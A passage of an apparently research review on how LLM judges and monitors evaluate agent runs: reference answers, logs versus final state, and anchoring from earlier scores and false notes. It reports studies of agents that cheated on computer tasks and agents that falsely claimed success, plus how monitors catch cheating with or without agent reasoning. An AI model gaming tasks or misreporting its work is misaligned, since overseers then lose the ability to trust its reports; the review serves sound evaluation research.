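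On the other two datasets, a bare request to revise also did harm. It did about as much as the blind judge on HaluEval's questions and by far the most of any option on GSM8K, apparently because a model with nothing new to check starts changing correct arithmetic. So some of the harm comes from pressure to revise, and a judge's false complaints add to it. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, blind advice again lowered the results on all three datasets, and informed advice raised them by 6 to 16 points. Larger writers might resist bad advice better than these two did, but the experiment didn't include any.

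### One right answer or many

Automated graders have long used reference answers. MT-Bench, a benchmark from 2023, gave its judge a model's answers to maths and reasoning questions as references. A newer question is when a reference answer helps a judge that could see the source material instead.

Kumar and colleagues compared the two on news summaries from FRANK and questions from HaluEval. For the summaries, the judge had to find the sentences with factual errors, and the reference was a correct summary written by a person.

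| What the judge saw besides the output | Summaries: errors found | Summaries: correct sentences flagged | Summaries: balanced accuracy | Questions: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 93% | 80% | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 84% | 31% | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 95% | 85% | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 | 0.903 |

On the summaries, giving the judge only the reference worked no better than giving it nothing. Giving it the reference along with the article more than doubled the false alarms and removed 82% of the gain in precision (the share of the judge's complaints that were right). On the questions, the reference alone gave the best result.

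How well a reference answer works for grading depends on how many good outputs the task allows. Suppose an article reports that a flood closed two roads and a school, and the reference summary mentions only the roads. A new summary that mentions the school is accurate, but a judge comparing it with the reference flags that detail as unsupported. If the question is which year a bridge opened, though, every correct answer agrees with the reference.

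That explains why the reference is a poor substitute for the article, but not why the judge did worse with both. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relies on comparing the two short summaries because this is easier than finding the right passage in the article. They did not test this directly. The summary result held up in three runs, but it comes from one dataset and one judge, and it depends on the matching model. The researchers added the question-answering test after their planned experiments.

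The reference also has a built-in advantage on the questions, because a correct answer repeats it and is easy for the judge to pass. Wrong answers make a fairer comparison, and on those the judge did only slightly better with the reference, catching 88% of them compared with 85% when it had the supporting facts.

References help most when the judge couldn't solve the problem itself. Zhou and colleagues had human experts compare 136 pairs of solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with the experts rose from about 0.34 to 0.71 when it saw the worked solution. A program that compared only the final answers reached 0.60. The worked solution probably helped the judge choose between two failed attempts, which the program had to score as a tie.

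They also separated the effects of different aids on Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images. These are Gemini 1.5 Pro's correlations with the average human rating:

| Information added | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.275 |
| Rating guideline | 0.317 |
| Image description | 0.346 |
| Reference answer | 0.571 |
| Reference answer and guideline | 0.628 |
| All three | 0.638 |

The reference answer accounted for most of the improvement. However, the human raters had the same reference answers, so part of the improvement may reflect a shared standard. The experiment shows that a reference brings a judge's ratings closer to those of people who use the same reference, but it doesn't establish that the ratings are more accurate.

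A reference answer doesn't always make grading worse on open-ended tasks. In *L2-Bench* (2026), judges graded 48 language-teaching tasks, and those given a reference matched human verdicts about as well as those given a plain prompt, or slightly better. The reference may not have misled them because they applied set criteria instead of looking for unsupported sentences. None of these studies tested references on agent runs. The login bug has many acceptable fixes, so a judge that treats one engineer's fix as the standard could make the same mistake as the judge of news summaries.

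### Faulty and incomplete references

A reference answer must be correct to help a grader. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. They then collected expert verdicts on 1,200 responses to finance, maths and reasoning questions and tested five judges with different references.

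Their measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the experts and 0 for agreement no better than chance. These are the figures for GPT-4o when it had to choose the correct one of two responses:

| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o could answer | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions GPT-4o could not answer | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

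When the judge can't answer a question, a reference it writes itself adds no new information and may make it more confident in its mistake. An expert's answer almost closes the gap, and a model's answer also helps if experts have confirmed it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement across the five judges was 0.69 with an expert's answer and 0.61 with GPT-4o's confirmed answer. It was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with an unrelated one and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that builders should at least have people verify their references.

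Judges don't always follow the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and asked judges whether an answer matched the reference. A judge that follows instructions should accept an answer that repeats the false reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% because it often relied on its own knowledge instead. The drop almost vanished when the new reference agreed with what the judge already believed. More detailed instructions did not solve the problem.

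The newer GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points, but the version that reasons before answering lost 14. A builder wants the judge to follow the reference when facts have changed since the judge's training, or when the reference contains something the judge couldn't know. But following the reference also makes its errors more likely to affect the verdict, so checking references probably matters more with these judges than with GPT-4o.

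References can also be correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines answers to factual questions from a public dataset. It estimates that about 30% of the answers marked wrong in the dataset are factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked right are factually wrong. On 26 correct answers that had been marked wrong, judges that saw only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, and judges that saw retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

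Feng and colleagues built a grader around that asymmetry. If an answer matches a reference, the grader normally accepts it. Otherwise, it consults a short note drawn from Wikipedia, and it uses its own knowledge only when the note isn't enough to decide. The Wikipedia search uses only the question, so the answer being graded can't influence which evidence the grader sees.

On new answers, this grader deducted an average of 0.08 from correct ones, while judges given only references deducted 0.16 to 0.20. But it gave wrong answers an average score of 0.07, compared with 0.03 from the strictest of those judges. That judge might still be the better choice for a benchmark that must never reward a wrong answer.

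Builders can test whether a judge uses its reference properly by having it grade answers whose correct scores they already know. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exam cases, gives three judges the case, a reference solution and the essay to be graded. For each case, it also submits three test answers for grading: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The first should score near the top and the other two near the bottom. If the polished solution to a different case scores well, the judge is rewarding legal style over legal analysis.

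## The agent's reasoning, actions and working environment

A grader learns what a good result looks like from the source material and requirements, but it depends on the record of the run to find out what the agent did. The record mixes the agent's account of events with output from the software the agent used.

### What each part of a run can establish

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for agents that operate phones, desktops and websites. The judge treats evidence as "attested" if it shows the state of the task, and as "asserted" if it records only what the agent intended or claimed. A database query is attested, while the agent's announcement that it has finished is asserted, as is a screenshot taken before the action whose effect is in question. The judge can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but can't rely on it alone to establish that the agent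 met a requirement.

The login bug shows what each part of a run can prove.

| Part of the run | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The agent wrote down a plan to change the password check | Whether it followed the plan, and whether the text gives its real reasons |
| Actions | The agent issued a command to edit the login file | Whether the edit took effect |
| Tool results | Two tests passed when the agent ran them | Whether the tests check the right thing, and whether a later edit broke the code |
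| Closing message | The agent told the owners that the bug is gone | Whether it is gone |
| Files and running website | The site now rejects an empty password | Whether the agent broke a rule along the way |

Sometimes the agent's final message is also the work it was asked to produce. If a user asks how long a drive takes, the grader has to see the agent's answer. The message proves what the agent answered, but not that the answer is right.

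A grader can check some requirements only by comparing two parts of the record. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that updated a report on a user's spending. The saved report listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent had retrieved totaled $1,832.48. A grader that saw only the report would have had no reason to doubt the figure.

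### Monitoring with and without the agent's reasoning

A monitor looks for misconduct, and whether an action is misconduct can depend on why the agent took it. An agent may delete a file to tidy up or to hide a mistake, and the command is the same in both cases. The agent's written reasoning may show which reason applied.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect harmful behavior from what a model writes. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that for monitoring to work, the incriminating reasoning behind any harmful action that requires reasoning must appear in a form the monitor can read. This differs from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, because a text could leave out much of what led to an action and still reveal the plan. The condition covers only actions that require reasoning, so an agent could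 tell a simple lie without writing anything revealing first.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a monitor is at detecting cheating when it can't see the agent's commentary. They had GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each of 3,632 runs looked, all from agents that had cheated on computer tasks. It rated each run once with the full record and again with only the tool calls and their results. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 2,352 legitimate runs.

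| What the monitor saw of the cheating runs | Area under the curve | Cheating runs caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.97 | 82% |
| Commentary removed | 0.92 | 44% |

The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen cheating run gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so guessing scores 0.5. This area fell only slightly because it averages over every alarm threshold. A monitor that may flag only 5% of legitimate runs has to use a high threshold, and without the commentary, far fewer cheating runs reached it.

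Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating. At a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor wrongly flags 495 legitimate runs whether or not it sees the commentary. With the full record, it also catches 82 cheating runs, so about one alarm in seven is real. Without the commentary, it catches 44, so about one in twelve is real.

Real monitors may gain more or less than this. The researchers had told the agents to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended, so the agents' commentary may be unusually candid. The legitimate runs received the same average rating in both conditions, which suggests that they kept their commentary in both. A monitor that never saw any commentary might rate legitimate runs differently.

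*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) finds the same ordering in models that run their computation through the same layers several times. Monitors given only the actions did much worse than those given the reasoning alone or the whole record. In several examples, a small model's reasoning linked its answer to a cue planted in the prompt, but its final answer did not mention the link. These examples were selected as illustrations, and they are single answers rather than long agent runs.

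### The agent's own report of success

What an agent writes during a run can help a monitor find misconduct, but it can also mislead a judge deciding whether the run succeeded. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents and compared the verdicts of 12 judges with the experts' labels. In one run, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened one from the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed.

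No judge in the study reached 70% precision, meaning that more than 30 of every 100 runs a judge marked successful had actually failed. The judges used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers didn't rerun them without the agent's reasoning, so the examples don't show how many of the errors came from misleading text.

One option is to withhold the agent's own account from the grader. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave their judge, WebJudge, the task, the actions and selected screenshots, but not the agent's thoughts or final response. They omitted the response partly because it often contained false statements and partly because some agents don't give one. On AgentRewardBench, WebJudge reached 73.7% precision with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini, although the o4-mini version rejected many successful runs.

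Another response is to keep the agent's account but let other evidence overrule it. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) score each run twice, first from the action history and then with the relevant screenshots, to expose unsupported claims. They report that their Universal Verifier passes almost no failed runs, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge and 45% for the judge from the WebVoyager benchmark. The figures for those two judges come from older models, whereas the table compares all three with GPT-5.2.

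| Judge | In-house set: failed runs passed | In-house set: successful runs rejected | Outside set: failed runs passed | Outside set: successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The outside set is the fairer test because the developers refined their judge on the in-house runs. On the outside set, the Universal Verifier still passed far fewer failed runs, but it rejected slightly more successful ones than WebJudge and many more than WebVoyager. That may be a good tradeoff when verdicts are used to select training data, since the agent learns mistakes from wrongly passed runs. It is less suitable for a benchmark, where wrongly rejecting runs understates an agent's ability.

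### What access to the working environment adds

A judge with tools can check the agent's claims for itself. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 516 runs involving web search, files, databases and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state and let the judge inspect it. With tools, GPT-5-mini's average F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3.

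Tools raised the judge's scores by 25 to 31 points on presentations but only 2 to 6 points on databases, perhaps because the log of a database task already contains many of the relevant results. Giving the judge more turns to investigate also raised its scores, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help. A strong model could make up for missing tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.0 without them, higher than GPT-5-mini with them.

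Sun and colleagues isolated the effect of reading stored data. On Android phone tasks, they first let their judge inspect only the screen and then let it read files and databases as well.

| What the judge could inspect | Successful runs recognised | Failed runs passed | Runs decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 19 of 33 | 3 of 41 | 45% |
| Screen, files and databases | 29 of 33 | 3 of 41 | 82% |

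Sun and colleagues' judge may abstain when the evidence is inconclusive, and the researchers count an abstention as a fail. Stored data mainly helped the judge decide cases where the screen didn't show enough. For example, a screen can show an edited note without showing whether the phone saved it. In one run, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three. Two simpler judges passed the run, but Sun and colleagues' judge found the extra videos in the phone's media store. Across three test environments, the judge rejected about 80% of false reports of completion.

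The final state can't replace the log, though. Sanayei and colleagues compared five judges, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 runs by a personal assistant, with human verdicts on 2,586 criteria. F1 here measures how well a judge identifies the criteria the agent failed to meet.

| Judge | Sees the final state | Sees the log | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron (the researchers' own) | Yes | Yes | 0.96 |
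| Gandalf | Yes | No | 0.92 |
| Archipelago | Yes | No | 0.92 |
| Autorubric | No | No | 0.65 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | Yes | 0.52 |

Autorubric received only the agent's response, and its low score shows that the response reveals little about a long task. Agent-as-a-Judge had access to everything and scored even lower, so a judge also needs a good way to find and use the evidence. Sauron searches the log and the final state with short queries, and a separate step checks each claim against its source before the claim can support a verdict.

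These judges differ in more than access, so the researchers also tested Sauron without the log, and its F1 fell by 0.15. That drop probably overstates the loss on ordinary runs, because the test set included runs with deliberately inserted faults, many of which were visible only in the log.

The inserted faults also show why a judge has to compare the log with the final state. In some runs with these faults, the agent's claims contradicted the final state. Gandalf and Autorubric flagged these runs less often than clean ones, even when they had the full log. Sauron detected most of the faults by checking the log against the state.

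Giving a judge tools has drawbacks. The judge can disturb the evidence it examines, so Sun and colleagues allow only commands that read data. Their judge reads the clipboard last because doing so changes the screen. Each check of a recorded run also takes tens of calls to tools and models. Tools don't make a judge independent either, since the tool-using judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment still deferred to a false note about an earlier review.

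### Screenshots and page text

For agents that use websites, the builder must also decide how to show the judge each page. A screenshot shows the layout, while an accessibility tree lists the page's elements as text, including some details that aren't visible. Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge the final page in each form, along with the agent's actions and reasoning.

| Form of the final page | Precision on success | Successful runs recognised | Repetitive runs recognised |
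|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 59.1% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 18.5% |
| Page text | 61.5% | 86.1% | 46.4% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 16.8% |

Adding page text to the screenshot lowered the judge's precision, and the researchers suggest that the extra information distracted it. The differences in precision are small and come from one small model, so they are weak evidence for any particular format. The effect was much larger when the judge had to say whether the agent had repeated itself, which depends on the sequence of actions. With both the screenshot and the page text in the prompt, the judge recognised only about a sixth of the repetitive runs.

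Later studies found no single best format either. Shi and colleagues found that screenshots worked best for word-processing tasks and a combination worked best for spreadsheets. On recorded web tasks, Sun and colleagues' judge was 80.0% accurate with screenshots, whether or not it also had page text. Adding the text let it decide 75% of runs from its own investigation, up from 33%. With page text alone, it could decide 85% of runs this way, but its accuracy fell to 76.7%.

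### Selecting and summarising long records

Long runs may contain more than a hundred screenshots, so WebJudge selects the most relevant ones before judging. A model lists the task's key requirements, describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5, then judges the run from the actions and the most relevant screenshots. Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge with two other methods on 300 web tasks, using o4-mini for all three.

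| What the judge saw | Agreement with people, all agents | Agreement with people, OpenAI's Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and the final screenshot | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| All screenshots and the final response | 78.7% | 78.3% |
| Actions and selected screenshots | 85.7% | 83.7% |

Operator produced especially long runs. A judge that sees only the last screen can miss a filter the agent set earlier, while one that sees every screen may overlook the few that matter. The comparison slightly favours WebJudge, because the human annotators also worked from the actions and screenshots without relying on the final response. *StructAgent* (2026) later used a similar judge with a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, and reports that the judge agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs (86%).

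Turning images into written evidence can help too. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a judge's verdicts matched people's 89% to 97% of the time when a separate step had extracted the evidence from the screenshots, and 58% to 72% of the time when the judge received the images directly. The improvement held for short and long runs. But the judge cannot recover details that the extraction step misses.

Summaries carry the same risk. In Lù and colleagues' study, a judge that used Llama 3.3 to read a summary of how the pages had changed during the run had a precision of 52.5%. A simpler judge using the same model received the actions, the reasoning and the text of the final page, and its precision was 67.7%. The two judges also used different instructions and scoring scales, so the summary may not explain the whole gap.

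Any selection of evidence depends on someone's idea of what matters. Rosset and colleagues choose screenshots separately for each criterion, so that evidence for one requirement doesn't displace evidence for another. They also search the whole run for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping basket, because nobody can list them all in advance.

A judge can also leave the record outside its prompt and search it as needed, as Sauron does. When Sanayei and colleagues put the full log into Sauron's prompt instead, F1 rose by only 0.01 and the cost tripled. Searching works well for questions such as whether the agent opened a particular account. It saves less when the judge must confirm that something never happened, because that can require reading the entire log. On a benchmark in which judges checked for 21 kinds of error, Sauron was more accurate than the other judges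 tested but cost about two to three times as much.

*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports that some monitors did better with less information.

---

This section leaves out OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, which the brief requires. The research tool blocked the paper's arXiv copy as "not to be used", and the researcher has asked whether the OpenAI-hosted copy may be used but has not had an answer. If the editor confirms that it may, the paper's definition and results belong under "Monitoring with and without the agent's reasoning".

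## Scores and verdicts from earlier reviews

An earlier score is someone's conclusion about the evidence from a run, such as the agent's actions and the files it leaves behind. Seeing that score can bias a new judgment towards it, even when the score is worthless. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) reported a similar effect in people in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

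This pull of an earlier number or verdict on a later judgment is called anchoring. The anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median guess was 2,250 when the problem on the blackboard began 8 × 7 × 6 and 512 when it began 1 × 2 × 3. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

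A judge that scores several qualities in one response is in a similar position, because it reads its earlier scores before writing the next one. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts' scores.

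That correlation doesn't prove anchoring, since GPT-4 might base its scores on one overall impression, which would make them similar even in separate prompts. A second test, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, moved coherence to different places in the list. The judge's coherence scores correlated with the experts' at 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. The drop is small and the models are old, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites the finding among its reasons for having judges assess one criterion at a time.

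### An earlier score below the pass mark

Some systems send a rejected answer back for revision and grade it again, often with the last score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what that score does to the next one. They compared three prompts:

| Prompt | What the judge saw |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The task, the answer and the rubric |
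| Revision | The same, plus a label saying that the answer was a revision |
| Earlier score | The same, plus the revision label, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score |

The judge scored each answer from 0 to 5, and an answer needed 4 to pass. The researchers drew the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was always a fail and contained no information about the answer.

The 20 tasks covered summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, with five of each. GPT-5.2 wrote one fixed answer to each task, meant to be "competent but not exceptional". None of the answers were agent runs. Eight models judged every answer 100 times with each prompt at each of four randomness settings, producing 185,271 usable scores.

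| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of answers passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The table compares the earlier-score prompt with the baseline. For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score lies below zero, though only just for Gemma and Llama 3.3. The two increases in the last column are within the margin of error. Susceptibility didn't follow model size, since scores changed most for the smallest of the three Llama models and least for the middle one.

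A small change in score can change many decisions when many answers lie near the pass mark. Gemma's average fell by 0.07 points, but it passed about 6 fewer answers in every 100, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 22 fewer. In a revision loop, a random number would send each of those answers back for another round.

The effect was weakest on code review, where scores fell by an average of 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual questions. Code may offer firmer grounds for a judgment, but the researchers didn't test this explanation. They used only five code-review texts, and results varied from model to model, so this is weak evidence that graders of code can safely see earlier scores.

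Scores near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise. To check whether this explained the result, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of judge and task with a baseline average of at least 3.0 and below 4.5. The score still fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points. The experiment doesn't show whether a high earlier score would raise the next one, because every earlier score was below the pass mark.

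### Why the number can't take all the blame

Besides the score, the earlier-score prompt has an attempt number and a different metadata layout from the revision prompt. An attempt number of 4 suggests three rejections, which could lower a judge's opinion by itself. The difference in results between the two conditions therefore reflects all these changes combined. To isolate the effect of the score, the researchers would need a prompt that keeps the same layout but replaces the score with an irrelevant number, such as a ticket number.

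They looked more closely at one creative-writing task on which GPT-4.1's scores had changed substantially. The average score was 5.00 with the baseline prompt, 4.80 with the revision label and 4.36 with the full metadata. GPT-4.1's output also includes the probability of each digit it might write. The score's first digit had a 93% chance of being 5 and a 7% chance of being 4 with the baseline prompt, but was almost certain to be 4 with the metadata. Changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference.

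This pattern looks more like a reaction to being told that the answer had failed before than like the effect in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, where 10 and 65 led to different estimates. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger Llama models showed little or no reaction.

The size of the earlier score did matter on another task, a summary about relativity. Each extra point in that score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27 points. The attempt number stayed at 2 and only the earlier score varied, so this is better evidence of anchoring on the number itself than the main experiment provides, though it comes from one judge and one text.

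### Earlier labels on 441 real cases

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used data from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled 441 cases as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to judge the cases again.

On the 222 cases the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label 21.6% of the time with the baseline prompt and 23.0% with the revision label. When the metadata included the classifier's wrong label, GPT-4.1 was correct only 11.3% of the time. The revision label made little difference here, so the wrong label probably caused most of the drop, although the attempt number also changed.

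For the 219 cases that the classifier had got right, the researchers invented a wrong earlier label. Seeing this label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of the cases correctly without the label, and it switched to the invented label in 17 of them, a harmful flip rate of 10.2%.

Both tests used only wrong labels, so they don't show how accurate GPT-4.1 would be if it saw the classifier's real labels on all 441 cases. It would lose 23 of its 48 corrections in the first group because of the wrong labels. The right labels in the second group could help it correctly judge some of the 52 cases it got wrong. If they helped with more than 23, showing the labels would improve overall accuracy.

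GPT-4.1 might not be much of a check on the classifier, even when it sees no earlier label. Under that condition, it got 215 of the 441 cases right, four fewer than the classifier. When the classifier was wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer 66% of the time. Withholding a label stops a judge from copying it, but the judge can still make the same mistake independently.

### A false note about an agent's run

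In Brown and colleagues' experiment on agent runs, tool-using judges deferred to a false note from a supposed expert even though they could inspect the finished work. The note was a confident statement either that the agent had left some requirements unmet or that it had met them all, whichever contradicted the judge's own first verdict.

The runs came from five datasets: database, file and web-research tasks from AJ-Bench, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, and software fixes from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives each judge's harmful flip rate.

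| Type of task | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| Files | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Web research | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Command line | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| Software fixes | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| All runs | 38% | 11% | 24% | 28% |

Every judge was affected on every dataset. The 77% figure is the least certain because it represents 36 of only 47 verdicts, while each figure for software fixes is based on more than 350. Sonnet had produced the runs for the last two types of task itself, so its low rates there may reflect a bias toward its own work.

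Opus was the most accurate of the four judges without the note, at 76.3%, but the note could also lower its accuracy the most. If a false note accompanied every verdict that a judge had got right, and no note accompanied the rest, Opus's accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. Sonnet's would fall only from 74.7% to 66.8%.

A much weaker note, whose writer admitted they had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished, still overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts across the judges and datasets, compared with 31% for the expert's note. The weaker note is closer to the casual remarks that end up in real prompts.

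### Wording, source, certainty and placement

To find out which features of a note matter, Brown and colleagues switched to a more sensitive measure. They gave Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a list of seven or nine types of error, and asked which types each run contained. Sonnet did this both without a note and with one that named every type on the list. The researchers then took the types that Sonnet had left unmarked without the note and calculated what percentage it marked with the note. A result of 100% would mean that Sonnet marked everything when it had the note.

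| What varied | Version of the note | Remaining error types marked |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | States that the errors are present | 65% |
| | Tells the judge to treat them as present | 46% |
| | Says they were flagged and should be checked | 22% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | No source | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier language-model judge | 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely" | 62% |
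| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Placement | System prompt | 77% |
| | User message after the run | 66% |
| | One agent message after the run | 43% |

Asking the judge to check for an error had about a third of the effect of stating that the error was there. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as neutral text of the same length. Repeating the claim in 25 messages scattered through the run had no more effect than putting it in one message at the end.

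The note from an earlier language-model judge influenced Sonnet least, which is reassuring for systems that pass verdicts from one model to the next. But that note was also worded slightly differently, describing the errors as "identified" rather than "pre-tagged." The comparison covers only one judge. It shows which notes influenced that judge most, but without an independent record of the errors in each run, it can't show how many of the extra errors were imaginary.

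### The stronger pull towards failure

Brown and colleagues also measured the effects of false notes of failure and false notes of success separately, across all four judges.

| Type of task | Correct passes changed to fails | Correct fails changed to passes |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 61% | 34% |
| Files | 50% | 18% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| Command line | 28% | 5% |
| Software fixes | 21% | 36% |

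On four of the five datasets, it was easier to persuade a judge to fail good work than to pass bad work. A grader can nearly always find some detail to criticise, while a missing file is hard to explain away. The pattern was reversed on the fifth dataset, which consisted of software fixes. The researchers suspect that the agents' own passing tests, which were visible in those runs, made a false fail harder to justify and a false pass easier. They also suspect that some of the judges had seen this well-known benchmark in training.

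Notes that falsely report success mislead the grader less often than notes that falsely report failure, but they may be more dangerous for a company deciding which agent actions to allow. In a benchmark, false reports of failure would understate what agents can do.

### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three types of failure by comparing each judge's record with and without the note.

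In over-trust, the judge reaches the right conclusion but then abandons it to defer to an expert. One agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge checked the database and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but then failed the run, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment".

A judge hallucinates when it invents a reason. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted all nine files correctly, then objected that the agent had worked in a backup folder instead of the real one. The judge's own check had shown that the folder the agent used was the one under evaluation.

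Under-investigation happens when the judge stops looking too soon. One agent was supposed to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees but had built its own tables with 12 rows. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. When a note said the work was finished, the judge never looked at the real tables and rated it 95% complete.

A panel of three language models sorted the harmful flips into over-trust, under-investigation and hallucination. It attributed 75% of Opus's flips and 67% of Sonnet's to over-trust, while the two open-weight judges' failures were spread more evenly over the three types. Three people then labelled 97 of the flips without seeing the panel's labels. By majority, they labelled 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination. The panel agreed with them on 74% of cases but reported hallucination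 almost three times as often, so its hallucination figures are probably too high.

More access to the run would do little to reduce over-trust, because the judge already has the decisive evidence. More effort may not help either. Both Claude judges flipped more often in the reviews where they took more turns, while the open-weight judges flipped less often. But each judge set the length of its own reviews, and difficult runs probably take more turns and leave more room for doubt, so the extra turns may not have caused the extra flips.

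### When the note was right

When a judge's first verdict was wrong, the note was true. It led Opus to correct 65% of its wrong verdicts, Sonnet 33%, Qwen 46% and GPT-OSS 42%. All four judges changed their verdicts more often after true notes than after false ones.

The panel of models attributed 33% of these corrections to better investigation, 38% to a new reading of evidence the judge already had, and 29% to the judge simply deferring to a note that happened to be right. In one case of better investigation, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge from reading the list. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was true. With a note saying that the run had failed, it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't on the list.

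The counts of harmful and helpful flips give an estimate of how accurate a real reviewer would have to be for such notes to help. Under the same assumptions as the earlier break-even formula, that accuracy is the number of harmful flips divided by the total number of flips.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy when a note contradicts every verdict | Break-even accuracy of the reviewer |
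|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 | 150 | 62.3% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 | 81 | 75.1% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 | 126 | 67.8% | 57% |
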